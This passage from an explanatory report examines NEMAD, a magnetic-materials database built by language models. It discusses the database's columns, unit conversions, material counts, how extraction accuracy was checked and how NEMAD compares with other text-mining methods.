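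Gemini plausibly converted scanned pages into text, and GPT-4o extracted the data. Old handbooks and articles often exist only as scans, so historical sources could have required a conversion step. Potier also reports Zang's suggestion that the project's technology could help libraries modernize their holdings by converting images to rich text, which preserves formatting. This is weak evidence at most for how the models divided the work, because Zang was talking about future uses and didn't attribute the ability to either model.

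The models' abilities don't settle the question either. *Extracting structured data from PDFs using Gemini 2.0 and Genkit* (2025), a tutorial from Google's app development platform Firebase, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to read handwriting in a PDF form and to return data in a fixed format. So Gemini could have converted the scans, extracted the data or done both. GPT-4o can also read images.

In *Machine-accelerated extraction of experimental superconducting parameters for physical insight and prediction*, another team used a later Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, for only the first of these jobs when working with scanned pages from a 1976 compilation of superconductor data. The model converted each image into a CSV table, and an ordinary program then cleaned the 605 rows by converting units, standardizing formulas and combining duplicates. A row could supply more than one measurement. After removing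 values it had already extracted from recent papers, the team had 639 additional measurements, covering 254 superconductors that were new to its collection.

If the New Hampshire team did something similar, the conversion step would be a new source of errors. If a model misread x = 0.1 as x = 0.7 in a faded table, even a perfect extraction would record the wrong composition. A reviewer would have to check the record against the original page to find the mistake, because the converted text would contain the same error.

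## What does an entry record, and what does the total count?

An entry in the 2024 version of NEMAD has fifteen columns. Nearly every entry has at least one blank column, since only about 3% have both a Curie and a Néel temperature. The table groups the columns and units that Itani and colleagues list in their preprint.

| Group | Columns | Unit or format |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Chemical composition | Text |
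| Temperatures | Curie, Néel, Curie–Weiss | Kelvin (K) |
| Structure | Crystal structure, lattice structure, lattice parameter, space group | Text |
| Magnetic properties | Coercivity | Oersted (Oe) |
| | Magnetization, remanence | Amperes per metre (A/m) |
| | Magnetic moment | Bohr magnetons (μB) |
| | Susceptibility | No unit listed |
| Source | DOI | Text |
| Experimental status | Whether the article is experimental | Yes or no |

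The DOI lets a reader check any value against the original article. The experimental column describes the article as a whole, so if an article reports both a measured Curie temperature and a calculated one, the column doesn't show which one is in the entry.

The Curie–Weiss temperature reflects how strongly a material's moments interact. In *Indirect prediction and screening of frustrated magnetic materials using machine learning*, Burganova, Piyanzina and colleagues (2026) used NEMAD's values to look for frustrated magnets, in which competing interactions prevent the moments from ordering until the material is very cold. They divided the size of the Curie–Weiss temperature by the Néel temperature. A material with a Curie–Weiss temperature of −100 K and a Néel temperature of 10 K has a ratio of 10, and physicists often treat a ratio above 5 as a sign of frustration. Most materials have only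 one of the two numbers, so the researchers trained a separate model to predict each.

The preprint lists the temperature columns as numeric, but some articles give a range. Before training their models, Itani and colleagues replaced each range with its midpoint. This introduces little error for a range of 300–320 K, but if the range covers a series of compositions, the midpoint may be a temperature that nobody measured.

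The structural columns are harder to use. The preprint mostly describes them by repeating their names, so it isn't clear whether a term such as "perovskite" belongs under crystal structure or lattice structure. Many entries also lack structural data. The team had 11,923 ferromagnetic compositions for predicting Curie temperatures, but only 5,176 entries when it also required a crystal system and space group.

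A NEMAD entry doesn't give the positions of the atoms, even when its structural fields are complete. Schoener and colleagues needed those positions for a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of neighbouring atoms, so they matched NEMAD's entries to files in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database. Matching by composition gave 8,213 entries with a Curie temperature. When they also required the space group to match, 3,821 remained.

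### Did the 2025 version change the columns?

The university and later users of the data don't list the columns of the 2025 version, but two papers suggest that the columns changed. Burganova and colleagues describe NEMAD as having more than 33,000 records with 19 features. The 2024 version has 26,706 entries and the 2025 version has 67,573, so the team may have used part of the larger version or a release from between the two.

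The other sign is that Mahata and Priefer's working file has 27 yes-or-no columns for magnetic class. The 2024 version has no magnetic class column, and 27 classes are too many to infer from which temperature columns are filled. The public data Mahata and Priefer used therefore probably had a new column for the type of magnetic order.

Their file has no columns for measurement temperature, treatment history or microstructure. It also lacks the source identifiers that the 2024 version included, so they may have dropped other columns too. The file therefore doesn't show whether the 2025 version records how each measurement was made.

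### Why one number per property can mislead

The invented manganite article in the previous section gave its coercivities at 10 K. The three records include the coercivities but not the temperature, because the 2024 version has no column for it. Someone looking for a room-temperature magnet would find La<sub>0.9</sub>Sr<sub>0.1</sub>MnO<sub>3</sub> listed with a coercivity of 60 Oe, but its Curie temperature is 150 K, so it isn't a ferromagnet at room temperature.

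Magnetization also depends on the applied field. Nieves (2019) defines saturation magnetization as the total magnetization reached in a field strong enough to align all the magnetic domains, the regions where the moments point the same way. Remanence is the magnetization left after the field is removed. NEMAD's column is labeled only "Magnetization", so it could contain a saturation value from one article and, from another, the value measured at the strongest field the laboratory could produce. The second value may be well below saturation.

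Coercivity also depends on how a sample was prepared. In oersteds, the unit NEMAD uses, Wang's range for neodymium magnets is about 9,400–25,000 Oe, yet an article might list all of these materials as Nd<sub>2</sub>Fe<sub>14</sub>B.

Mahata and Priefer found a similar spread in NEMAD's data. In their cleaned file, 164 compositions had more than one record with both a Curie temperature and a coercivity. The median gap between a composition's highest and lowest Curie temperatures was 42 K, and its highest coercivity was typically about 4.2 times its lowest. Differences in processing and measurement conditions could explain much of this, but Mahata and Priefer also list parsing and transcription errors as possible causes. Because those conditions are missing, a user has to go back to the articles to tell a real difference from a mistake.

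Some of the missing information was in the composition column, where Burganova and colleagues found that many material names included comments on synthesis conditions, particle size, isotopes or sample form. They deleted the comments so that a program could read the formulas, then averaged duplicate measurements.

Averaging is reasonable for a model that predicts transition temperatures from composition alone, but it would work badly for coercivity. The two heat-treated samples in the previous section, with coercivities of 90 Oe and 25 Oe, would average 57.5 Oe, which is wrong for both.

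One way to keep this information is to treat a processed material as a separate item. Suzuki's *A material dictionary database to extract information on permanent magnets* lists the alloy (Ce,Nd)-Fe-B and a hot-deformed magnet of the same alloy under separate names. Separate columns for temperature, field and treatment would be easier to search, but they would make extraction harder because the language model would have to link every condition to the right value.

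### When a unit conversion needs more than the article gives

Articles often report magnetization per gram, in emu/g, because a sample is easier to weigh than to measure by volume. NEMAD uses A/m, a unit of magnetization per volume, so the conversion requires the sample's density. For a magnetization of 100 emu/g and a density of 7.87 g/cm³, which is the density of iron, it works like this:

100 emu/g × 7.87 g/cm³ = 787 emu/cm³

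787 emu/cm³ × 1,000 = 787,000 A/m

Only the density in the first step varies by material. For an oxide with a density of 5 g/cm³, the same 100 emu/g would be 500,000 A/m. If an article doesn't give the density, it has to come from another source, and Itani and colleagues don't explain how the pipeline handled such cases. Copying the number without converting it would put 100 in the A/m column, which is too low by a factor of 7,870 for the iron example. A user might notice that error for a strong magnet, but a weakly magnetic powder could plausibly have such a low value.

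Coercivity is easier to convert because 1 Oe is about 79.6 A/m for any material. Converting a temperature from Celsius to kelvin only requires adding 273.15, but this can make the value look more precise than it is. The highest Curie temperature in Mahata and Priefer's cleaned file is 1,394.15 K, which is exactly 1,121 °C, so the decimals almost certainly come from the conversion.

The last two magnetic columns have a different problem. A magnetic moment in Bohr magnetons (μB), the natural unit for an electron's moment, can be given per atom or per formula unit. Mahata and Priefer calculated 2.26 μB per atom for an ordered iron-cobalt alloy, FeCo, which is 4.52 μB per formula unit. Both values are correct, but the preprint doesn't specify which one the column should contain.

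Susceptibility, the strength of a material's magnetic response to a field, has no listed unit. When defined by volume, it is a pure number in SI units, but its value in the older cgs system is about 12.6 times smaller. Some articles report it per gram or per mole instead. Anyone comparing susceptibilities across entries would need to check the units in the original articles.

### How many distinct materials are there?

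Itani and colleagues call the 26,706 entries in the 2024 version "magnetic materials", but one compound can have several entries because each entry records a unique combination of composition, structure and magnetic properties.

The data for the team's classification model allow an estimate of the number of distinct compositions. NEMAD contains only magnetic materials, so the team added 11,389 non-magnetic ones from the Materials Project to teach the model the difference. The combined set had 28,168 unique entries. This is more than NEMAD's own total, but only because of the added materials:

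28,168 − 11,389 = 16,779

The 2024 version therefore had about 16,800 distinct compositions, or one for every 1.6 entries. This is an estimate because the team may have removed unreadable formulas or merged duplicates among the added materials. Itani and colleagues give the combined total as 28,128 on their poster, which would lower the estimate to 16,739.

The team's data for predicting temperatures include 11,923 ferromagnetic and 5,389 antiferromagnetic compositions. The total of 17,312 is only 533 more than this estimate. The extra 533 may be compositions that appear in both groups, either because one article reports both a Curie and a Néel temperature or because different articles report one each.

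The count also depends on how researchers clean the data. Ajaib, Nasir and Rehman (2025), in *Explainable AI for Curie Temperature Prediction in Magnetic Materials*, started with the same 26,706 entries and removed duplicates, ambiguous entries and those without a usable Curie temperature. They divided the remaining materials by chemical similarity into groups of 4,744, 4,826, 2,730 and 760, for a total of 13,060. That is about 10% more than the NEMAD team's 11,923 ferromagnetic compositions. Ajaib and colleagues may have kept some materials with both temperatures that the NEMAD team left out, or their program may have treated more formulas as distinct.

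Counting compositions can also underestimate the number of materials, because the same atoms in the same proportions can form different crystals. Schoener and colleagues allowed for NEMAD rows that share a formula but have different space groups or magnetic properties. When several such rows matched a single crystal structure, they chose one at random.

There is no comparable count of compositions for the 2025 version. At the 2024 ratio, its 67,573 entries would cover about 42,000 compositions. Mahata and Priefer's results come from 1,686 records of 1,043 compositions, almost the same ratio, but their file is a small and specialized part of the database. If the 2025 version accepts entries without a transition temperature, as they report, it may include many more coercivity measurements of familiar alloys, and the number of compositions could be well below 42,000.

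The Concord Monitor's phrase "67,573 magnetic materials" therefore probably overstates the number of distinct materials considerably, as would "67,573 compounds".

The university's announcement also doesn't clearly separate measurements from predictions. Potier describes the entries as "including 25 previously unrecognized compounds" that stay magnetic at high temperatures. For the 2024 version, the team removed materials already in NEMAD before searching the Materials Project for candidates, so none of its candidates were entries. If the team did the same in 2025, the 25 compounds are predictions made with the database and aren't among its 67,573 entries.

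### What the 2024 version contains

The 2024 version classifies 65% of entries as ferromagnets and 33% as antiferromagnets based only on which transition temperatures each entry has. Physicists usually report a Curie temperature for ferrimagnets too, so the 65% probably includes many ferrimagnets.

Together, the entries contain 84 elements. Iron, cobalt, nickel, manganese, lanthanum, strontium and copper are common. About 40% of the compounds have three elements, and most of the others have two, four or five. Many contain no rare earths.

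The preprint reports that almost 22% of "the compounds" have Curie temperatures above 600 K, roughly the Curie temperature of a neodymium magnet. According to the poster, the percentage refers to ferromagnetic compounds, so it amounts to about 2,600 of the 11,923 ferromagnetic compositions rather than almost 5,900 of all 26,706 entries. Another 51% of the ferromagnetic compositions have Curie temperatures below 300 K, so they are of little use as permanent magnets at room temperature.

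The mix of materials also reflects the team's reliance on Elsevier journals, which probably left out many antiferromagnetic oxides. By contrast, most entries in the hand-compiled MAGNDATA collection are antiferromagnetic, according to Schoener and colleagues. One likely reason is that MAGNDATA collects detailed magnetic structures, which physicists often determine with neutrons. Neutrons are particularly useful for studying antiferromagnets because these materials have little or no overall magnetization to measure.

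The imbalance may also have affected the team's classification model, which correctly identified 90% of the ferromagnets in tests but only 76% of the antiferromagnets. Itani and colleagues suggest that the model did worse on antiferromagnets because it had fewer examples of them. Adding journals from other publishers would supply more examples, but the database still wouldn't be a representative sample of all magnetic materials, because physicists study some families far more than others.

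## How was extraction accuracy checked, and what does the check show?

To check the 2024 version of NEMAD, Itani and colleagues drew 200 records at random, compared each by hand with its original article, and reported an overall precision of 0.97, meaning that about 97% of what they checked was correct. This is a better measure of the data's accuracy than the 83.2% reported for the earlier system, which mostly measured whether the articles were relevant. However, the preprint's main text doesn't define a correct record and leaves the details to a supplement.

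The only account of a check on the 2025 version is second-hand. Lu (2026), in *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model*, cites the 2025 NEMAD paper as a case where a second language model read the same sentences as the first, but gives no sample size or score. The university and later users of the data don't give an accuracy score for that version either.

The 0.97 therefore applies only to the smaller database. At least 40,867 of the 67,573 entries in the 2025 version, or 60%, weren't in the database when the team drew its sample.

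### What precision and recall measure

Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct. Recall is the share of the items in the sources that the system extracted correctly. The formulas are:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of correct items extracted, FP (false positives) is the number of wrong items extracted, and FN (false negatives) is the number of items in the articles that have no correct record.

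Suppose an article reports Curie temperatures for ten compositions, and the model returns eight records. Seven are correct, and the eighth has the right formula but another sample's temperature. Precision is 7/8, or 87.5%. Recall is 7/10, or 70%, because two compositions have no record and a third has the wrong temperature.

A reviewer who checks a sample of the finished records against the article can find the wrong temperature but not the two missing compositions, because they have no rows to sample. If the model had returned only one record and it was correct, this check would give a precision of 100%, even though recall was only 10%.

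NEMAD's recall is unknown because the preprint reports no test of it, although the team ran a similar test on its earlier system. A proper estimate requires a random sample of the roughly 40,000 articles. The reviewer could count missing compositions while checking a record against its article, but a sample drawn from the database's records would exclude every article from which the pipeline extracted nothing, and would be more likely to include articles with many records.

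High precision doesn't imply high recall. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Scientific Information Extraction*, Schneider, Maitra and colleagues (2026) asked three models to extract facts from one machine-learning paper and scored correctness and completeness separately. Everything Claude 4.5 Sonnet reported was correct, but its completeness score was 0.80.

### How much could chance have affected the result?

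A precision of 0.97 corresponds to 194 correct records out of 200. A different random sample might have contained 191 or 197. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true values that fit such a result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured precision (0.97), n is the sample size (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With these numbers, the formula gives:

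(0.9796 ± 0.0255) / 1.0192 = 0.936 to 0.986

The true precision of the 2024 version was plausibly between 93.6% and 98.6%. At the measured error rate of 3%, about 800 of its 26,706 entries would be faulty, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 370 to 1,700.

At the same 3% rate, about 2,000 of the 67,573 entries in the 2025 version would be faulty, with a range of roughly 900 to 4,300. This assumes that the larger database is as accurate as the smaller one, which is uncertain because the team added another model and, apparently, historical sources.

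The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for mistakes by the reviewers, who also built the database. If they could see the model's answer while reading the article, they may have been more inclined to accept a plausible value.

A sample of 200 can also miss rare errors. An error that affects one record in 500 would affect about 53 entries in the 2024 version, but there is a 67% chance that none of them would be in the sample. The check is also less precise for columns that are rarely filled. If only 20 of the sampled records had a coercivity and all 20 values were correct, the lower end of the Wilson interval for coercivity accuracy would be 84%.

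### Did the team score records or fields?

These calculations assume that the team scored whole records, counting a record as wrong if any value in it was wrong. Scoring each field separately usually gives a higher accuracy.

*Can LLMs Predict Polymer Physics Just by Reading Synthesis and Processing Prose?* (2026) includes a manual audit of 120 records, which shows how much measured accuracy depends on whether each part of a record is scored separately or the record is scored as a whole. The sample was right in all 120 records, the property in 109, the value in 113 and the unit in 113. Accuracy averaged 94.8% across these four parts, but only 101 records (84.2%) had no mistakes.

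If NEMAD's 0.97 is a score for individual fields, the share of entries with an error could be much higher than 3%. If an entry has six filled fields, each with an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the chance that all six are right is 0.97⁶, or about 83%. About 17% of entries, or roughly 11,000 in the 2025 version, would then contain at least one error. The real number would probably be lower, because errors tend to occur together. For example, a model that mixes up two samples may get several properties wrong in the same entry.

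"Overall precision" in the preprint could describe either method. Neither would necessarily count a blank field as an error, even if the article reported the value, because omitting a value lowers recall, not precision.

### Which errors can a comparison with the article catch?

Comparing a record with its source works well for some errors and not at all for others. The examples in this table are invented.

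| Error | Example | Can the comparison catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | The record gives 260 K, but the article gives no temperature | Yes, because the value isn't in the article |
| Wrong composition | Sample C's Curie temperature appears with sample A's formula | Yes, if the reviewer traces the sample labels |
| Wrong unit | The article gives 97 °C, and the record gives 97 K | Yes, if the reviewer checks the unit as well as the number |
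| Calculated value taken as measured | The record presents a DFT prediction as an experimental result | Only if the reviewer checks how the authors obtained it |
| Error in the article | The authors measured 310 K but printed 130 K | Usually not, because the record matches the article |

Language models may mislabel correct values more often than they invent values, the error people most often associate with them. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, found no confirmed invented values while building a database of electro-optic materials, which bend light differently when a voltage is applied. In one of their earlier runs, nearly half of the wrong results were correct numbers with the wrong label or measurement condition.

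Lu had more trouble with invented records. The extraction model proposed 19,576 records for a database of superconductors (materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature), and 8,076 of them named something that isn't a superconductor. Lu describes this error as typical of a model reading a reference list. NEMAD's 2024 pipeline removed references before extraction, which should have reduced the risk of such errors.

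When a record pairs a value with the wrong composition, a quick search of the article can make the record look correct because the value appears in the text. An early version of Lu's database listed a copper-oxide superconductor with a critical temperature of 39 K. The article gave that number for magnesium diboride, which it discussed in the same paragraph as the copper oxide.

Unit errors can be just as easy to overlook. Manoj and colleagues found four values for potassium niobate that were ten times too small because the pipeline had copied the digits correctly but attached the wrong unit.

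Whether a calculated value counts as an error depends on what the database is supposed to contain. Lu accepts a calculated temperature as correct if the article reports it for that material, and marks it as a prediction. NEMAD's 2024 version is meant to contain experimental data, so the same value would be an error there. The "Experimental" column describes the whole article, so it may not reveal the error. Labeling each record separately can also miss calculated values. A model that audited 500 of Lu's records identified 38 calculated values, but the database had marked only 23 of them as predictions. Lu's records cover hydrogen-rich superconductors, where predictions are unusually common, so this rate may not apply to magnets.

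A correct number can also end up in the wrong column. Foppiano, Lambard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mining experimental data from materials science literature with large language models* that "T<sub>C</sub>" can mean either the Curie temperature or a superconductor's critical temperature. An article about a material that is both magnetic and superconducting could easily cause this error.

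### Keeping the sentence behind each value

Several projects from 2026 use stronger checks that could also work for NEMAD. One is to store the passage that supports each value. In Lu's pipeline, the extraction model has to supply a quotation with every number, and a program confirms that the quotation is in the article and refers to the right material. The database keeps the quotation, so a reader can check the value without searching the whole article.

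An entry in NEMAD's 2024 version identifies its source only by the article's DOI. Adding quotations from the article would make invented values much easier to find and speed up manual checks. Manoj and colleagues estimate that checking a value takes seconds when the page, table cell and original wording are available.

Lu's rule would need changes for NEMAD. The formula La<sub>0.9</sub>Sr<sub>0.1</sub>MnO<sub>3</sub> may not appear in an article that gives only a general formula and x = 0.1, and 370 K won't appear if the authors wrote 97 °C. The database would have to store the original wording alongside the converted value. This would also help when a model rewrites a chemical formula into a plausible but wrong one, a problem described in *LLM-driven materials knowledge extraction* (2026).

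A record can be wrong even when the quotation supporting it is genuine. One article in Lu's collection gave a critical temperature of 109 K for a single layer of iron selenide on another material. The database recorded this value for ordinary iron selenide, whose critical temperature is about 8 K. The quoted sentence contained both the number and the name, so the record passed the check.

### Physical limits and comparisons between articles

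Some values are impossible, so a program can flag them without checking the article. Lu rejects critical temperatures above 200 K for every family except the hydrogen-rich superconductors. NEMAD could use a similar rule for Curie temperatures, perhaps sending anything above 1,400 K to a reviewer, since cobalt's is about 1,390 K and few if any materials exceed it. A program could also flag negative temperatures in kelvin. This would catch europium oxide's −204 °C if the pipeline copied it as −204 K, but would miss 97 °C copied as 97 K, because 97 K is a possible Curie temperature.

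Comparing columns would catch other errors. A sample's remanence can't be higher than its saturation magnetization at the same temperature, so an entry where it is higher probably has a wrong unit or combines values from two samples.

Simple checks, mainly rules about which values a crystal's symmetry allows, can catch errors even when only one article describes a material. Manoj and colleagues examined 112 values from three articles that their pipeline had already accepted and found 30 defective. The checks caught 21 of the 30, and the other nine didn't break any of the rules.

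Rules can also cover every record, so they can find errors that a small random sample would miss. *ORCHID* (2026) describes such checks on 77,540 records of thermodynamic data, of which 15,528 (20%) were corrected. Some corrections may have affected only labels, so the share of wrong numbers may be below 20%. An earlier clean-up of the same data found energies printed per formula unit but labelled per atom. NEMAD's magnetic moments could have the same mix-up in units.

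Finding an error in the article itself usually requires other evidence, such as measurements from different laboratories. Manoj and colleagues compare each value with the median of at least three reports. A value that differs by a factor of about ten probably has a unit or decimal error. This method fails when later articles copy the same wrong number, because the copies can outnumber the correct values.

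It would also have limited use for NEMAD. The 2024 version has only about 1.6 entries per distinct composition, so most compositions probably have fewer than three reports. Lu groups critical temperatures that are within 1 K of each other, which would probably be too strict for NEMAD because samples of the same composition can differ. Mahata and Priefer don't assume that the alloys in the entries they took from NEMAD were uniformly characterized. A wider limit would catch only large errors.

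Burganova and colleagues removed compositions with conflicting values from their NEMAD data. After all their cleaning, they had 3,942 compounds for predicting Néel temperatures. Removing conflicts is reasonable for training a model, but it can discard correct measurements along with wrong ones. Manoj and colleagues prefer to set doubtful values aside and record why, so that someone can review them later.

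### Using a second model as a reviewer

Lu also had two DeepSeek models that had not taken part in the extraction review 500 records. Each model received the full article and judged whether the value was in the text, whether the text was about the right material, and whether the value was measured or calculated. One model judged both the value and the material to be right in 93.4% of records, and the other did so in 91.8%. Both models accepted 453 records, both rejected 27, and they disagreed on 20.

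Agreement between the models doesn't prove that a record is correct, because they come from the same company and may make similar mistakes. They also read the same converted text as the extraction model, so they couldn't detect errors from the PDF conversion. Such errors would matter for any scanned pages used for NEMAD's 2025 version.

The check's accuracy also depends on how much of the article the second model receives. Lu found that a model given only the sentence containing the value rejected correct records, because the material's name could be elsewhere in the article. This would be a particular problem in papers on magnetic materials, whose results sections may refer only to "sample A". The 2025 check could have had this weakness if it used only the same sentences, as Lu's description suggests.

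The main benefit for NEMAD would be scale, since a second model could check all 67,573 entries for roughly the cost of another extraction. People could then review the entries it rejected. They would also need to check a random sample of the accepted entries to estimate how many errors the model had missed.

Showing a model other models' answers is a less reliable way to fill gaps. When Schneider and colleagues tried this, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correctness rose from 0.87 to 1.00, but its completeness fell from 0.80 to 0.67. The test covered only one article, so it shows that this trade-off can happen, but not how often.

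A simpler option is to run the same extraction twice and compare the results. *LLM-driven materials knowledge extraction* cites a system whose runs agreed about 87% of the time. The NEMAD team could review the entries that differ between runs, although this would miss any mistake the model made both times.

### Building a labelled test set

The most complete check is to have people read a set of articles and record every relevant value before they see the model's output. Comparing the two lists gives both precision and recall. Manoj and colleagues did this with 303 values from 16 articles. When they had the model also read images of the pages, recall rose from 0.37 to 0.43 but precision fell from 0.46 to 0.38. A check of finished records would have shown only the fall in precision.

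The comparison needs rules for deciding when two answers match. Foppiano and colleagues convert material names to chemical formulas and compare them element by element. Ordinary text matching is risky because "Ca" (calcium) and "Cr" (chromium) differ by only one letter. For copyright reasons, one of their test sets, a labelled collection of superconductor articles called SuperMat, isn't publicly distributed, so its answers are less likely to have been in the models' training data.

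With a similar set of magnetic-materials articles, the team could calculate NEMAD's first recall figure and separate scores for each column. Running both the 2024 and 2025 pipelines on it would also show whether the newer one was more accurate.

The hand-compiled MAGNDATA collection already provides part of the reference data for checking NEMAD. Schoener and colleagues used its transition temperatures to test models trained on NEMAD. Comparing those temperatures directly with NEMAD's Néel temperatures would be an easy check, although someone would have to read the articles behind any large differences to find out which database was wrong.

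## How does the method compare with other ways of mining magnetic data?

Researchers have mined magnetic transition temperatures from articles with hand-written rules, with small language models trained on labelled sentences, and with prompted large language models such as the GPT-4o used for NEMAD. An invented sentence shows how these methods differ:

> Iron and cobalt have Curie temperatures of 1,043 and 1,394 K, respectively.

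The correct output is two records, one pairing iron with 1,043 K and the other cobalt with 1,394 K. Matching each metal to its temperature is the hard part, because two metals and two temperatures can form four pairs.

### Rules and learned sentence patterns

ChemDataExtractor, a text-mining toolkit from the University of Cambridge, originally relied mainly on hand-written rules. It splits a sentence into words, tags the chemical names, and compares the result with phrases that a programmer has listed in advance. A rule for "(material) has a Curie temperature of (value) (unit)" would work on many sentences but fail on the sample sentence, which has two materials, two values and only one unit. A programmer could add a rule for that arrangement, but authors can phrase the same fact in many ways.

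Court and Cole (2018), in *Auto-generated materials database of Curie and Néel temperatures via semi-supervised relationship extraction*, supplemented the rules with Snowball, an algorithm that learns sentence patterns from examples. They collected 870 known facts from 400 articles by hand, and Snowball turned the sentences containing them into 606 patterns. One pattern almost fits the sample, with two compounds, the words "have a", a Curie temperature, two values, a unit and "respectively".

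Snowball scores the similarity between a new sentence and each pattern, with the words between the names and numbers counting for 80% of the score. It then calculates its confidence in the extracted fact:

confidence = 1 − (1 − c₁s₁)(1 − c₂s₂)…

Here c is the share of known examples that a pattern gets right, and s is its similarity to the new sentence. Suppose a pattern with c = 0.9 matches the sentence with s = 0.85. The confidence is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, which is below Court and Cole's threshold of 0.8. If another pattern with c = 0.8 also matches with s = 0.85, the confidence rises to about 0.92 and Snowball accepts the records.

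The resulting database had 39,822 records from 68,078 articles. In a check of 200 records, 73% were completely correct. Snowball produced only 1,350 of the records, because it received only the sentences in which the rules had found a temperature but no compound. 82% of its records were correct, compared with 66% of those from the rules alone. Court and Cole acknowledge that the precision of a random sample should tend towards 66%, since the rules produced nearly all the records. They estimated recall at 56%, using 50 articles.

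For bismuth ferrite (BiFeO<sub>3</sub>), their most common inorganic compound, they obtained an average Néel temperature of 644 K and an average Curie temperature of 1,097 K after removing outliers. Both agree with accepted values, but bismuth ferrite's Curie temperature is ferroelectric, not magnetic. The extracted value can therefore count as correct in a precision score and still easily mislead someone looking for high-temperature ferromagnets.

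In *A dataset of Curie and Néel temperatures*, Kelly and Cole (2025) rebuilt the collection with newer software. They extracted 56,037 records from 108,181 articles, with 61% recall and 72% precision, almost the same precision as seven years earlier.

The new version of Snowball mainly reduced the work required. It took minutes to set up because its developers had already trained it on sentences about band gaps, the energies that determine whether a material conducts electricity. For comparison, Kelly and Cole also wrote a conventional set of rules, which took weeks and about 1,800 papers to refine. The rules still failed on sentences that listed several compounds and temperatures, like the sample. Snowball scored 11% higher than the rules on precision but 14% lower on recall.

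Unlike NEMAD's 2024 version, Kelly and Cole's dataset includes the sentence behind each record.

### A small model trained for the task

BERT is a type of language model from 2018 that represents each word according to its context. It is far smaller than GPT-4o, and researchers usually train it further on labelled examples of one task. In *A rule-free workflow for the automated generation of databases from scientific literature*, Gilligan, Cobelli and colleagues (2023) trained three BERT models to extract Curie temperatures.

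One model decides whether a sentence is likely to contain a Curie temperature, and another labels the materials and temperatures. In the sample, these would be iron, cobalt, 1,043 K and 1,394 K. If there were only one of each, the workflow would pair them automatically. Here it has to list all four combinations, and the last model judges each one:

| Pair | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Iron, 1,043 K | Yes |
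| Iron, 1,394 K | No |
| Cobalt, 1,043 K | No |
| Cobalt, 1,394 K | Yes |

The last model was the weakest step, with 72% precision and 64% recall on a small test set. It also improved the finished database only slightly. Gilligan and colleagues compared the extracted temperatures with hand-compiled values for 262 compounds and found an average error of 50 K, compared with 52 K when they skipped this model and accepted every possible pair.

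The sample would also be difficult because pure elements were a significant source of error. "Iron" in an article may refer to a small amount of iron added to another material. The extracted temperatures also had a suspicious peak near 300 K. Gilligan and colleagues suggest that the models may have extracted room temperature by mistake, since authors often mention it in the same sentence, although recent research may also have favoured materials that order near that temperature.

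The workflow extracted 55,000 relevant sentences from about 180,000 articles, then 3,518 entries from those sentences. The number of entries is sometimes given as 3,613, but Gilligan and colleagues report 3,518 in both their text and their results.

One test compared a BERT workflow with ChemDataExtractor on the same 200 abstracts, which contained 45 Curie temperatures. Both had 67% precision, but ChemDataExtractor's recall was 49% and the BERT workflow's was 31%. Combining their results raised recall to 64% and lowered precision only to 64%, so the methods often missed different values.

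Unlike a generative model, BERT can't invent a number, because it only labels words already in the text. Gilligan and colleagues chose it partly for that reason. They also worried about the fees for commercial models and the hardware needed to run large ones.

### Prompted large language models

With a prompt like NEMAD's, GPT-4o would receive the sample sentence along with most of its article and write both records directly. Nobody has to program a rule for "respectively" or label examples of it, because the model has learned from ordinary text how the word works.

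The method's larger benefit is in extracting facts that don't fit in one sentence. Snowball and the BERT workflow process sentences separately, although ChemDataExtractor has other steps for tables and for linking nearby text. Ning, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*, searched 200 papers by hand and found 220 band-gap records. Of these, 82 were in tables and 70 needed information from more than one sentence, with some in both groups. The proportions may differ for magnetic data, but a sentence-by-sentence method would miss many records.

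One of the earlier magnetic databases built with a large language model covers magnetocaloric materials, which change temperature when a magnetic field is applied or removed and could be used in refrigerators. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Magnetocaloric Material Discovery*, started with 8,000 abstracts. They gave a GPT model several examples of the output they wanted, then used another prompt to check each table it produced against the abstract and remove any numbers the abstract didn't contain.

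This produced 6,615 entries with an estimated precision of 85%. Removing organic materials and alloys left 1,426 entries at 90%. The team matched 752 of those to the Materials Project and corrected them by hand, which raised the estimate to 99%. An earlier magnetocaloric database, made with an older text-mining toolkit, had 2,910 entries. Abstracts are easy to obtain, but they leave out most of an article's measurements, which is a good reason to use nearly the full text, as NEMAD does.

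Polak and Morgan (2024) developed ChatExtract, which extracts data through a conversation with a language model. After the model gives a value, follow-up prompts suggest that it may have made a mistake and instruct it to check the value. With GPT-4, the method reached 90.8% precision and 87.7% recall on data about bulk modulus, a material's resistance to compression.

Later projects have extended this work to tables and longer texts. *Automated Extraction of Multicomponent Alloy Data Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a conversational workflow with separate stages for paragraphs and tables. Ghosh (2025), in *Automated Extraction of Material Properties using LLM-based AI Agents*, processed about 10,000 full articles on thermoelectric materials. On a test set of 50 papers, GPT-4.1's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.91 for thermoelectric properties and 0.82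 for structural data. In *LitXBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview extracted five mechanical properties one at a time, with precision between 0.82 and 0.96 and recall between 0.93 and 1.00.

These systems still have trouble matching properties to the right materials. *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (2025) analyses 40 errors from a system that extracts data in several stages. In 62.5% of them, the system confused one thing with another, mostly by assigning one material's property to a different material. A large language model may handle the sample sentence easily but still make this kind of mistake across a whole article.

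Sun and Peng's MagTrace looks up one material at a time. Given a material's name, it searches four literature databases, reads the open-access articles and reports the magnetic orders they support, with citations. It scored 0.839 on a scale from 0 to 1 that covers correctness, detail and citations. The language model it uses scored 0.676 when given the abstracts from a single search, and 0.548 without a search. For a question about one compound, MagTrace is probably more useful than a NEMAD entry, because it can include new articles and describe how the magnetic pattern repeats through the crystal. It is less practical for building a large training set.

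### Why the scores can't be ranked

The table shows the published scores for the main projects.

| Project | Data | Precision | Recall | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
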